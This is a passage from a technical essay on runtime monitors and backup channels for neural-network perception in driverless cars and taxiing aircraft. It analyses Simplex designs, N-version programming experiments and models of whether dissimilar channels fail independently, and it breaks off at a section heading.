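With diverse sensing, the second system can be simpler than the main one. It can draw a generous box around every object without distinguishing cyclists from pedestrians or working out where a driver is looking. Bloomfield and Rushby find it plausible that this simpler model is more trustworthy but say this is hard to demonstrate. If the two models stay separate, their disagreements can cause false alarms. Merging them can introduce new errors, as it did in Uber's car, which kept changing its classification of the woman partly because it prioritized first one sensor and then another. Bloomfield and Rushby consider even a merged model only weakly assured.

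Bloomfield and Rushby would prefer a car that uses its model to predict what its sensors should detect next. If a vehicle the car has been following suddenly disappears from view, a conventional perception system might just delete it. A predictive system would treat the disappearance as a surprise and look for a cause, such as a white truck that is hard to see against the clouds and now hides the vehicle. The car could then slow down or change lanes before it detected the truck directly. They present this as a long-term research goal.

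Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, illustrate layered monitors with the example of a cardboard box on the road. The main system recognises the box and plans to drive over it. The emergency system detects only an unknown obstruction and brakes hard at the last moment. A learned safety system between them could have detected the obstruction earlier and made the car change lanes as a precaution. Engineers have to design the layers together, because the main system must avoid manoeuvres that are safe but would trigger the backup.

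Engineers can design each backup for one task under very narrow operating conditions, which Bloomfield and Rushby call micro-ODDs. An example is preventing forward collisions on highways below 80 mph. A radar with emergency braking might suit dense traffic, while a highway backup could look further ahead and reduce speed gently. If all the backups were active at once, they might cause too many false alarms, so a selector turns off the unsuitable ones. Bloomfield and Rushby expect the selector to need machine learning, but think its task is simple enough that this may be acceptable. The selector is still critical to safety, because if it misclassifies a city street as a highway, it may turn off the backup that would have braked for a pedestrian.

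Explanations work better for decisions than for perception. When a network rejects a loan application, it can also output what change would have led to approval, and a conventional program can compare this with the lender's policy. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that such explanations can be manipulated. For a car, they suggest a program that uses general knowledge to reject implausible detections. If the network detects a bicycle on a motorway, the program might classify it as a picture on the back of a truck. But the same rule would reject a real cyclist on the motorway. The program also couldn't help with a pedestrian the network had missed, because there would be no detection to check.

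### Perception Simplex and the lidar guarantee

*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) combines a learned driving system with a conventional obstacle detector whose limits engineers can calculate. The study began with four fatal crashes that had public investigation reports. In three of them, the car failed to detect a truck or a crash barrier in its path. The fourth was the crash in Tempe. Bansal and colleagues therefore concentrated on one fault, the failure to recognise that an obstacle exists.

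Avoiding a collision takes much less information than driving well. The car needs to know how far away an obstacle is and which part of the road it blocks. It doesn't need to know what the obstacle is, or its exact height unless the car might pass underneath. It also doesn't need to detect anything completely hidden behind another obstacle, since it will avoid the one in front. If the car underestimates the distance, it brakes too early, but if it overestimates, it may brake too late, so the detector needs a firm limit on overestimates.

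The detector is an existing program called Depth Clustering, which uses a lidar with a vertical stack of lasers. It separates obstacles from the road as follows:

1. In each direction, the lasers hit a series of points, starting on the road near the car and moving outwards.
2. The program calculates the slope of the line between each point and the next. The slope is about 0° along a flat road and 90° up the back of a truck.
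3. If the slope changes by more than 10° from one pair of points to the next, the program classifies the new point as part of an obstacle, along with the points above it.

Bansal and colleagues proved that this method must detect an upright obstacle if two neighbouring beams hit it. The slope goes from 0° on the road to 90° between the two points on the obstacle in two changes, so at least one change must be 45° or more, well above the 10° threshold. If only one beam hits the obstacle, detection depends on how high the beam hits and how far away the last point on the road is.

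The beams spread apart with distance, so an obstacle further away must be taller to guarantee detection. Bansal and colleagues worked out that the program detects an obstacle at distance x if its height is at least ax + b, where a and b depend on the lidar and the program's settings. For a lidar used in Waymo's public driving data, the exact minimum height stayed below half a metre out to 75 m. They also worked out versions of the condition for sloping obstacles, sloping roads, measurement errors and obstacles that start above the ground, such as a truck's trailer.

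### From detection distance to a speed limit

A car is safe from a stationary obstacle if it can stop within the distance at which it is certain to detect the obstacle. If D is that distance minus a safety margin, a is the braking rate and L is the longest processing delay, the highest safe speed is

v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL.

In simulation, Bansal and colleagues assumed an obstacle 0.75 m high, a deceleration of 7.5 m/s² and a delay of 0.01 seconds, which gave a speed limit of 17.71 m/s, or about 40 mph. These figures imply that D is only about 21 m, although the simulated lidar had a range of 100 m. The speed limit came from the gaps between the lidar's beams rather than its range, so more closely spaced beams would raise it.

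The assumed delay seems too short. The measured times were up to 38 milliseconds for detecting obstacles and up to another 10 for comparing the results with the network's. Including both would lower the limit to about 17.4 m/s. The change is small, but the guarantee holds only if the calculation includes every delay.

Weather matters much more. As a rule of thumb, Bansal and colleagues estimate that haze cuts a lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth. The simulated car would have to stay below about 12 m/s with a range of 10 m, and its limit would drop to under 4 m/s, or 8 mph, with a range of 1 m. So the car also needs a reliable way to measure visibility, which Bansal and colleagues leave to other work.

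While the car is driving, the safety layer compares the obstacles it detects with those the network reports. If the network has missed one that the car might hit, the safety layer applies the brakes. Braking is its only response, so it cannot steer around an obstacle.

The safety layer releases the brakes once the network detects the obstacle, even if the network then plans to hit it. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a deer that jumps in front of the car. Hitting the deer may be better than swerving into other traffic, and the safety layer cannot determine which is worse. It therefore protects against obstacles the network misses, but not against bad decisions about obstacles the network has detected.

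### How well the lidar detector worked

Bansal and colleagues tested the detector on 16 clear-weather scenes from Waymo's data. The scenes contained 98,224 labelled obstacles, counting each appearance separately. The researchers excluded obstacles too close for the main lidar's beams to reach the road first and those the car was in no danger of hitting, which left 7,565.

An automatic comparison found that the detector had registered 7,402 of these cases. Bansal and colleagues inspected the other 163 by hand. They attributed 153 to inaccurate labels, and in the other ten the program had split one vehicle into two boxes. They concluded that the detector had missed nothing. Even if all 7,565 cases were independent, this result would show, with 95% confidence, only that the detector misses fewer than about one obstacle in 2,500. The evidence is weaker than that because many cases show the same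 obstacle a moment later.

They then ran 2,400 simulations in which a car approached a stationary vehicle at speeds from 5 to 40 m/s. In a third of them, they removed the vehicle from the learned driving system's reported detections. Below 17.71 m/s, the safety layer did as well as a car that braked fully from the start. Above that speed, it had more collisions.

Perception Simplex comes close to the conventional lidar check that would let a driverless car's network stay at QM, but it has important gaps. The guarantee covers only obstacles that are stationary or moving away, so it doesn't cover a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van. Very dark, shiny or transparent surfaces may not return the lidar's light. The proof covers only the step that separates obstacles from the road. The program then groups points and filters out noise, and if the filter removed a real obstacle, the guarantee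 would no longer hold.

### Synergistic Simplex and the use of network outputs

A car with Perception Simplex may brake for an obstacle beside its lane, because the safety layer does not know where the lanes are. A neural network can usually find them, but it is unverified, and safety engineers normally forbid a verified component to rely on an unverified one. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) sets out conditions under which a verified component may do so.

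In their design, when the safety layer rejects the network's plan, it can send the network the location of the missed obstacle and request a new plan. If the new plan passes the safety check, the car follows it. Otherwise, the car brakes. This is safe under the usual Simplex assumptions because the network only supplies another proposal for the switch to check.

Information from the network to the safety layer is riskier. Bansal and colleagues draw the driving software as a diagram in which arrows show how faults can spread from one function to another. They then sort the network's outputs by their position relative to the obstacle detector:

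- **Upstream outputs** feed into the obstacle detector. The safety layer may not use them, because one fault could then make both the network and the safety layer miss an obstacle.
- **Downstream outputs** depend on the obstacle detector. Bansal and colleagues exclude these too, because using them would create a loop that their analysis does not cover.
- **Independent outputs** have no path to or from the obstacle detector. The safety layer may use these.

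The safety layer uses lane detection, which is treated as independent, to divide the road into three zones. It brakes for a missed obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the accelerator for one in a neighbouring lane and ignores anything further away.

The main theorem states that the safety layer prevents an obstacle detector failure from affecting the car as long as the lane detector works. It doesn't cover the case where both fail. Suppose a lane error has a 50% chance of causing a dangerous plan by itself and a 50% chance of misleading the safety layer, and an uncorrected missed obstacle has a 90% chance of causing a dangerous plan. When both detectors fail, the chance of a dangerous plan is 95% with the network alone, 72.5% with Synergistic Simplex and 50% with Perception Simplex. Using the lanes therefore reduces needless stops but gives up some of Perception Simplex's protection.

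Bansal and colleagues argue that this doesn't weaken the guarantee, because a car with faulty lane detection is already unsafe. Perception Simplex would not stop it from drifting into oncoming traffic, for instance. This is true of the guarantee as they define it. But if a car misjudges its lane and also fails to detect a stopped truck, Perception Simplex would still brake for the truck, while Synergistic Simplex might not.

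### Is lane detection really independent?

Lane detection and obstacle detection are independent in the sense the theorem requires, but they can still fail together. Bansal and colleagues call two functions independent if neither uses the other's output. They acknowledge that both detectors use the same sensor inputs. Low sun, for example, could hide the lane markings and a pedestrian in the same image. In their test system, both outputs also come from one end-to-end driving model, TransFuser++.

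The problem also affects the rule against using upstream outputs. Suppose one program cleans up the camera images before both detectors receive them. The rule bars the safety layer from using the cleaned images directly, because a fault in them could affect both layers. But the lane detector uses them, so the fault can still reach the safety layer through the lane boundaries. To rule this out, engineers would have to look for shared causes further back, including sensors, preprocessing and training data. A separate lane detector that used conventional image processing on another camera would share fewer of these causes, though heavy rain could still affect both.

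### The tests of Synergistic Simplex

Bansal and colleagues tested the lane information in the driving simulator CARLA, in daylight and clear weather with no other traffic. To imitate a missed obstacle, they recorded the network's actions on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present. They ran each design ten times with the obstacle in the car's lane and ten times with it in a neighbouring lane.

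| Design | Collisions, obstacle in the car's lane | Routes completed, obstacle in a neighbouring lane | Average time for completed routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10.5 seconds |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 15.3 seconds |
| Synergistic Simplex, lane information only | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 15.1 seconds |

The lane information prevented most of the needless stops without causing any collisions. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, neither Simplex design completed the route, because each run ended once the car had stopped. Bansal and colleagues tested replanning separately in another simulator, nuPlan, because TransFuser++ cannot accept instructions about obstacles. The car completed its route in 29 of 39 runs in nuPlan. The team has not yet tested both kinds of communication in one system.

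The experiments also assumed that lane detection was correct throughout, so they show what the design gains when the theorem's conditions hold, but not how often those conditions hold. The obstacles were also stationary, whereas the woman in Tempe walked across neighbouring lanes before she reached the car's. If a network had missed her, the three-zone rule would have done no more than release the accelerator until she entered the car's lane.

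### Keeping an aircraft on the runway

Perception is easier to check when the object's position is already known. Boeing's experimental taxiing system, often called TaxiNet, uses a neural network to estimate from camera images how far an aircraft is from the centreline of a runway or taxiway. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes how Collins Aerospace added monitors to such a system. The monitors can estimate the same distance without a neural network, using a runway database and other sensors.

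| Monitor | How it works | When the system uses it |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | Adds up measured velocities to track the aircraft's position | Normally |
| Conventional image processing | Finds the painted centreline from its edges and pattern | When GPS is unavailable or less accurate |
| Inertial | Adds up measured accelerations from the last good position | When neither of the other estimates is available |
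| Network confidence | Checks whether the camera image resembles the training data | To help decide whether to resume after slowing or stopping |

The order reflects how quickly errors grow. A constant error of 0.05 m/s in GPS velocity produces a position error of 3 m after a minute, so the system uses the painted line to correct the position. A constant error of 0.01 m/s² in acceleration produces a position error of 18 m in the same time, so the inertial monitor is useful only briefly.

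The system selects the monitor with the highest confidence and uses it to give one of three commands: normal, slow or halt. The command depends on where the aircraft would stop as well as where it is now. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates. This avoids some unnecessary stops, which can leave the aircraft blocking a runway. Collins used formal specifications to generate the programs that select the monitor and the command, along with a proof that the programs are correct.

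To test the monitors, Cofer's team used badly trained networks. One, trained only on morning images, had to steer at four in the afternoon, and another, trained only on afternoon images, had to steer at noon. The monitors intervened to maintain safety in both cases. According to Assured Autonomy, the DARPA programme that helped fund the work, the demonstration used Boeing's Deep Taxi platform. The demonstration shows that the design can work, but two cases are too few to estimate a failure rate.

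The monitors check only the aircraft's position relative to the centreline, so they will not detect a vehicle parked on it. Cofer also asks whether engineers can always find a monitor and a backup that are easier to verify than the network. For taxiing they could, because a database already contained the runway's position.

### NASA's choice between two networks

A later NASA project used a monitor to choose between networks as well as to override them. In *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, He and Schumann studied an unmanned aircraft that follows a runway's centreline with a camera on its right wing. They had two trained networks and a simulator. Their analysis program ran the aircraft down the runway under many conditions, choosing each new test to learn more about where the system worked and where it failed.

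One experiment simulated a patch of dirt on the camera lens. The first network was more accurate overall but failed when the dirt covered certain parts of the image, while the second was less sensitive to dirt. The monitor can therefore switch to the second network when it detects dirt over one of those parts. If neither network meets the requirements, the monitor hands control to a verified conventional fallback.

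He and Schumann write the switching rules in temporal logic, which lets a rule refer to how long a condition has lasted. In one example, the monitor changes networks only if the image has been blurred for at least ten seconds and the new network has not been active in the past 20 seconds. Like a dwell time, this prevents rapid switching. But an aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s travels 50 m in ten seconds, so the rule for handing control to the fallback has to act much faster. They also describe a gradual handover, which avoids sudden movements.

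They describe the monitor as giving an assured result that the selected network is performing safely, even though the network is unassured. This claims too much if the rule depends on a map of good and bad conditions from simulation. The monitor can apply the rule correctly and the selected network can still fail in a condition the simulations didn't cover. The conventional monitors in Cofer's design provide stronger protection, because they measure the aircraft's position instead of predicting which network will estimate it well.

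### Learned monitors and conventional ones

Engineers can state a conventional monitor's limits in advance, such as the shortest obstacle it can detect at 50 m. Conventional monitors often miss dangers outside those limits and may intervene needlessly. Learned monitors can use much richer information, including whole camera images, but nobody can say exactly when they will fail.

Engineers can build a learned monitor in several ways. It can check whether an input resembles the training data, as Cofer's confidence monitor does. It can estimate how uncertain the main network's answer is, for instance by comparing several separately trained networks. Engineers can also simulate many situations and train the monitor to recognise those that caused failures, but it may not recognise a kind of failure that never occurred in the simulations.

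*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) applies uncertainty estimates to a network that works out an aircraft's position and orientation from camera images. Uncertainty suits this task because the network always gives an answer, which the monitor can reject if the uncertainty is too large. A pedestrian detector is harder to monitor this way because, if it misses a pedestrian completely, it reports no object that could have an uncertainty. Both kinds of network can also give wrong answers with low uncertainty. Bansal and colleagues point out that uncertainty estimates can flag unreliable answers but cannot give a deterministic guarantee.

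The risk from a learned monitor depends largely on what it is allowed to do. If it can only add braking to a conventional monitor's commands, its errors may cause needless stops, but the conventional monitor still brakes for everything it detects. If it can cancel braking, one error can remove protection the car would otherwise have. The lane detector in Synergistic Simplex can do this, as can a selector that turns off backups for particular situations. Engineers therefore need much stronger evidence for a learned component that can cancel an intervention than for one that can only request it.

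## Do dissimilar channels fail independently?

A conventional channel protects a vehicle from a network's errors only if the two don't fail at the same time. Experiments with software have repeatedly shown that joint failures are more common than they would be if failures were independent. Suppose each of two channels fails on one demand in 1,000, where a demand is a situation that requires a correct response, such as an obstacle in the road. If the channels failed independently, both would fail on about one demand in a million. Designers would like to rely on this calculation because it would let them build a very reliable system from two ordinary channels.

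### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

The best-known experiment tested N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs to the same specification and a voter takes the majority answer. In Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), 27 students each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether a simple anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. The students, nine in Virginia and 18 in California, were not allowed to discuss the project with each other.

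Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. Every program got a different set so that the tests would not filter out shared mistakes. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared their answers with those of a thoroughly tested 28th program.

Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 of the million inputs. According to the Shape of Code blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), two or more programs would have failed on the same input about 127 times if the failures had been independent. This happened 1,255 times, and eight programs failed on each of two inputs. Chance can't plausibly explain so large a difference, so Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption that the programs failed independently.

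Some pairs of programs were much further from independence than others. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one of the California programs failed on all of them, where independence predicts less than one joint failure. Another Virginia program and another California program failed together 15 times, close to the 11 that independence predicts.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs. For example, the programs had to check whether three points lay on a straight line. One way is to calculate the angle at one of the points, which is 0° or 180° if the points are in line. More than one programmer forgot the 180° case. One program failed 231 times because of this, including on all 37 inputs where another program did. Knight and Leveson blamed such mistakes on gaps in the programmers' knowledge of geometry, not on the specification.

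### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped invent N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that the experiment used a small program, weak testing and an undisciplined development method, and that students had written the programs as coursework. They claimed a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had failed less often than those in any of the critics' experiments with published failure rates. The student with the most experience of real-time programming had made several of the same mistakes as others. The critics' largest experiment used a 64-page specification, compared with six pages in Knight and Leveson's, but much of the extra length prescribed algorithms, which left the teams less room to differ.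 The critics also hadn't tested whether their programs failed independently. A NASA experiment with 20 programs, which used a development method close to the critics' own, did test for independence and also rejected it.

This reply is convincing on independence, but it does not show that a second version is useless, and Knight and Leveson never said it was. In their data, a majority vote among three programs failed on about 40 inputs in a million on average, compared with 700 for a single program. If the failures had been independent, the vote would have failed on about one in a million. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) adds that some groups of three were less reliable than some single programs, so the average does not guarantee the reliability of any particular system.

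Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to AI coding agents, varying the agent, the underlying model and the programming language. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests, and 27 of those programs never failed in a million further tests. At least two of the other 21 programs failed together on 429 of the million tests, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

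Most of the failures involved the same piece of geometry. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three. If the points form a long, thin triangle, that circle can be much larger than the smallest circle that covers them. Programs in all three languages and from several companies' agents made this mistake.

Voting reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, but much of the improvement came from outvoting a single program that had failed 10,469 times. Without that program, the single-version average would have been about 173. The groups of three that failed at all averaged about 416 failures, and none had more than 419. Apparently, most groups either never failed or had two members with the circle mistake and failed on nearly all the same inputs. Voting therefore works well against one unusually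 bad program but poorly against a mistake that many programs share.

### Why separately built channels fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that failures can coincide even if the teams never influence each other. They gave each demand x a number θ(x), which later work calls its difficulty. This is the probability that a program from a randomly chosen team would fail on that demand. Two independently chosen programs both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all demands gives

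P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ),

where E means the average and Var the variance, a measure of how much the difficulty differs between demands. The first term is the answer that independence gives. The variance is never negative, so the true answer is never lower. The two are equal only if every demand that can occur is equally difficult.

Suppose that 1% of situations are hard, that each channel fails in 10% of the hard ones, and that neither ever fails in the rest:

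1. Each channel fails on 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 of all demands, or one in 1,000.
2. Independence predicts that both fail on 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million.
3. In a hard situation, both fail with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.
4. Hard situations make up 1% of demands, so both fail on 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or one in 10,000.

Each channel fails in 10% of hard situations and never in others, so its overall failure rate is 0.1%. Within the hard situations, the two channels fail independently. But if the first channel has failed, the situation must be a hard one, so the chance that the second fails too is 10%, not 0.1%. Both channels therefore fail together 100 times as often as they would if their failures were independent across all situations.

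The size of the error depends on how concentrated the difficulty is. In every row below, each channel alone fails once in 1,000 demands.

| Share of demands that are hard | Each channel's failure rate in hard situations | How often both fail |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.1% | One in 1,000,000 |
| 10% | 1% | One in 100,000 |
| 1% | 10% | One in 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 100% | One in 1,000 |

In the last row, the second channel adds no protection. Engineers who test each channel separately and record only its overall failure rate cannot tell which row describes their system.

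Majority voting can increase the chance of failure in the hardest situations. If 60% of programs fail in a situation, at least two out of three randomly chosen programs will fail in it about 65% of the time. Adding a second channel doesn't have this effect when either channel can prevent the accident alone, for instance by braking.

The same reasoning applies to hardware. Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* generalises a model in which components fail more often in some operating environments than in others. If heat makes two pumps more likely to fail, they will tend to fail together on hot days, even if they share no parts.

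### When the channels have different weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that both programs come from the same pool of possible programs. Littlewood and Miller extended the model, in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, to channels built by different methods. Each method now has its own difficulty function, and the formula becomes

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

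The covariance is positive if demands that are hard for method A tend to be hard for B too. It is negative if they tend to be easy for B, and the two channels then fail together less often than independent channels would.

Suppose low sun, which makes up 1% of demands, is hard for a camera, and very dark obstacles, a separate 1%, are hard for a lidar. If each sensor fails in 10% of its own hard situations and never elsewhere, each fails once in 1,000 demands, but they never fail together.

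Real sensors are unlikely to be so complementary. If each fails in 9% of its own hard situations and 1% of the other's, both fail on about one demand in 56,000. This is over five times better than two channels with the same weakness, but 18 times worse than independence. The 1% is ten times each sensor's overall failure rate. To do better than independence in this example, each sensor would have to fail in less than about 0.05% of the situations that are hard for the other.

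Littlewood and colleagues knew of no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application. Calculations from Knight and Leveson's programs gave a positive covariance. An experiment with errors planted by researchers gave a negative one, but Littlewood and colleagues call that case rather contrived. They still think it reasonable to expect some benefit from using different methods, because the demands that are hard for one method will rarely be exactly those that are hard for another.

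A dissimilar channel can still be too unreliable to help much. Suppose a backup fails on 20% of demands, regardless of how hard they are for the network. Its failures are independent of the network's, but if the network fails once in 1,000 demands, the two fail together once in 5,000. The two channels in the first example share a weakness, yet they fail together only once in 10,000.

### What this means for a network and its backup

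In a Simplex design, the relevant failure rate is how often the monitor and backup fail after the network has made a dangerous error. Their coverage is the fraction of those errors that they catch and correct. In the example with 1% hard situations, a backup tested on a random sample of demands would succeed 99.9% of the time, but its coverage would be only 90%. Engineers therefore have to test the backup on situations in which the network fails, which may be difficult to find if the network is good.

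Littlewood and colleagues cite an early measurement of a similar arrangement. In a recovery block, a test checks the main program's output, and a second program takes over if the test fails. An experiment with professional programmers found that this prevented about 70% of the failures the main program would have caused alone. This is a useful improvement but far below the coverage a driverless car would need. The experiment dates from 1985 and both programs were conventional software, so the result is weak evidence of what a modern network and backup could achieve.

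A network and a conventional detector should have less in common than two programs written from the same specification. A network may miss an overturned truck if its training data included few of them, while a lidar program that detects steep surfaces can find it as easily as any other truck. But a dark, low object on a wet road at night may be hard for both to detect. If the conventional detector is simple enough, it may have no design faults, but it can still fail because of a sensor or an assumption it shares with the network.

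Engineers can also keep the car out of the hard situations. If the car in the first example could recognise and avoid nine-tenths of them, each channel would fail on about one demand in 10,000, and both would fail together on about one in 100,000. Joint failures would be ten times rarer, although the channels' failures would be no more independent.

### Causes that dissimilar channels still share

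Two channels can run completely different software and still depend on the same things. The dependent failure analysis in ISO 26262 is meant to find these shared dependencies.

| Shared cause | How it can defeat both channels | How engineers can separate the channels |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Both use the same false speed | Give the backup its own sensor of another type |
| Power | A drop in voltage resets both computers | Use separate supplies |
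| Timing | A clock error makes old data look current to both | Use separate clocks and check the age of data |
| Specification | Both teams follow a requirement that omits a hazard | Derive the backup's requirements separately |
| Operating assumptions | Both assume a dry road | Measure the road's grip or allow for the worst case |
| Map or training data | A new barrier is missing from the data both rely on | Let the backup detect obstacles without that data |
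| Weather | Heavy rain hides an obstacle from both | Use different physical principles, or stop driving |

Separating the teams can also have drawbacks. Littlewood and colleagues report that Boeing decided against separately written software for the 777 because it would have restricted communication between software and system engineers. Boeing considered that communication an important defence against mistakes in the requirements.

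On the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, on 4 June 1996, the same fault disabled both the active inertial unit and its backup, because they shared software and the assumptions behind it. The two identical units measured the rocket's motion. Their software came from the Ariane 4 and converted a value related to horizontal speed into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster, and the value became too large. The backup unit shut down first, and the active one followed less than a tenth of a second later. The main computer then treated the active unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles sharply, and the rocket veered off course and broke up.

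Different software would not necessarily have saved the Ariane 5 rocket. The official inquiry found that the requirements for its inertial units did not include Ariane 5's trajectory, so a second team working from the same requirements could also have designed its software for the slower Ariane 4.

Identical programs do not always fail together, because some faults appear only in a particular internal state. Littlewood and colleagues cite records from Tandem computers, which ran two loosely synchronised copies of the same software. The second copy kept the system running through 82% of software failures. In Ariane 5, though, both units received almost the same inputs and did the same calculation, so the second unit gave no protection.

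Air France flight 447 is a case of shared sensor failure. On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the Airbus A330's airspeed probes over the Atlantic. All three probes were the same model. The aircraft's computers detected that the speeds disagreed, disconnected the autopilot and left the crew to fly with simpler control laws and without reliable airspeed readings. The crew raised the nose until the aircraft stalled, and did not recover even though the readings returned within about a minute. All 228 people on board died. The monitoring and handover worked as designed, but the pilots, who were the backup, relied on the same probes as the autopilot.

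Using different types of sensor makes them less likely to fail together, but they still can. According to *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), it is reasonable to assume that cameras, lidars and radars fail independently in some isolated conditions, such as sunlight that blinds a camera but not a radar. That assumption can be wrong when software freezes or delays the data before the car combines it. Errors in calibration, which tells the car where each sensor points, can also mislead the whole system while every sensor appears healthy. For example, a direction error of 1° shifts the estimated position of an obstacle 50 metres away sideways by nearly 0.9 metres, which may be enough to put it in the wrong lane.

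*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) criticises the usual practice of merging camera, radar and lidar data into one channel, which provides overlapping views but no independence. It therefore proposes keeping the sensing channels separate, so that a car can continue safely on one when the other is unavailable. Separate channels also keep an error in the merging software from affecting everything. However, the paper calls the channels independent because of how they are built, which doesn't show that their failures are statistically independent, since the same heavy rain may impair both.

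### Beta factors

Reliability engineers often allow for shared causes with a beta factor, β, which is the fraction of a component's failures that also disable its redundant partners. If each of two similar components fails with probability Q, then

P(both fail) ≈ βQ + ((1 − β)Q)².

With Q at one in 1,000 and β at 10%, shared failures contribute one in 10,000 to the pair's failure probability, and independent failures contribute less than one in a million. Even with a β of 1%, the pair would fail about ten times as often as it would if the channels failed independently.

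Engineers can estimate β by scoring a system's defences. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) describes a hardware method with eight categories, including physical separation, diversity, testing and safety culture. β ranges from 0.1% for the best possible scores to 30% for the worst. These limits were chosen to match published figures for hardware, and a later version of the method served as a basis for the hardware model in IEC 61508.

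This works fairly well for parts such as pumps and relays, because many similar ones are in service, most failures come from wear in a single part, and operators can count how often several fail together. It works less well for design faults. Identical copies of a program contain all the same faults, so β may be close to 100%. For programs written separately, there are usually too few recorded failures to estimate it. Shorthill and colleagues note that IEC 61508 prefers qualitative methods for avoiding and controlling software failures. Their version for nuclear plant software lets β range from 0.1% to 99.9% and gives more weight to diversity and to the similarity of the programs' inputs. The scores still rest on expert judgement, because the data are missing. Nuclear regulators avoid the need for such an estimate when they require designers to assume that a shared software fault has occurred.

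The beta-factor model assumes that components have equal failure rates, so it fits a network and a conventional backup even less well. Suppose the network fails once in 1,000 demands and the backup once in 100,000. Applying a β of 10% to the network would mean that both fail together once in 10,000 demands, which is impossible because the backup alone fails less often than that. β would also change with operating conditions. A car that moves from a dry region to a foggy one may have a much higher share of joint failures, even if neither channel has changed.

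### What researchers have measured in perception

Shared errors have been measured much less often in perception systems than in ordinary programs. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) studied the correlation between errors of separate vision networks. If the errors were independent, developers could test each network to a modest failure rate and multiply the rates, which would save an enormous amount of test driving. The preliminary results indicate that developers cannot assume independence, even when the networks use different sources of data. The paper suggests training networks specifically to make less correlated errors, but cautions that its findings do not directly apply to sensors as different as cameras, lidars and radars.

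More recently, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested solutions that 12 separately trained language models wrote for 224 programming problems. For each pair of solutions, it compared the number of tests that both failed with the number expected if they failed independently. For example, if one solution fails 10 of 100 tests and the other fails 20, the expected number of shared failures is two. The solutions shared far more failures than expected, though failures overlapped less between solutions from different models than between solutions from the same model.

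Voting among three solutions achieved only 43% of the improvement in reliability that independence would have allowed, and voting among solutions from a single model achieved less than 30%. The choice of model mattered much more than the choice of programming language or the wording of the instructions. These results are a good reason to doubt that retraining the same kind of network, or changing the software around it, will produce an independent second channel, though they don't measure how often two pedestrian detectors miss the same person.

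Very few tests have measured whether learned and conventional methods fail independently, and those of Perception Simplex do not. Its lidar detector missed none of the relevant obstacles in the Waymo recordings, so there were no joint failures to study. The network's misses in the simulations were artificial, so they cannot show whether real misses occur in situations that are also hard for lidar.

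To measure this directly, researchers would run both detectors on the same recordings and count the obstacles that each missed and that both missed. Suppose that, out of 100,000 obstacles, the network misses 1,000 and the lidar detector misses 100. If the misses were independent, we would expect one joint miss. If there are 20, the lidar detector fails on 2% of the obstacles the network missed, 20 times its overall rate. Researchers should also count misses separately for rain, fog, darkness and unusual objects, because clear-weather recordings may contain hardly any of the situations that are difficult for both.

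The labels must come from a source that does not share the detectors' weaknesses. If people label obstacles from the lidar data, they may overlook a dark object that returned no laser light, and a joint miss of that object would go uncounted. Knight and Leveson faced a similar problem, because their reference program could have had the same fault as all the others. Counting any such hidden failures would only have strengthened their case against independence, but omitting them from a test meant to show that a car is safe would make the car appear safer than it is.

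Even a careful count can only measure joint failures that are common enough to occur in the recordings. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the extreme reliability life-critical systems need. Directly checking that both channels fail together no more than once in a billion hours would take about as long as testing the whole system without assuming independence.

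## How much safety can be claimed for the whole, and does retraining change it?

Testing a whole vehicle down to a very low accident rate takes so long that engineers would like to test the parts separately and combine the results. If the network creates dangerous situations at a rate h, and the monitor and backup have a coverage c, then

accident rate = h × (1 − c).

Suppose the network creates one dangerous situation every 10,000 km (the rate h), and the monitor and backup handle 99.9% of them (the fraction c). The car would then have one accident every 10 million km. Engineers could measure h by driving and c in simulation, which would take far less testing than counting accidents directly. After retraining the network, they would only have to measure h again.

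Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, call this solution "illusory". The formula is correct if both numbers describe the same network in the same conditions. The mistake is to measure coverage with one network and apply the result to another.

### Why coverage belongs to the pair

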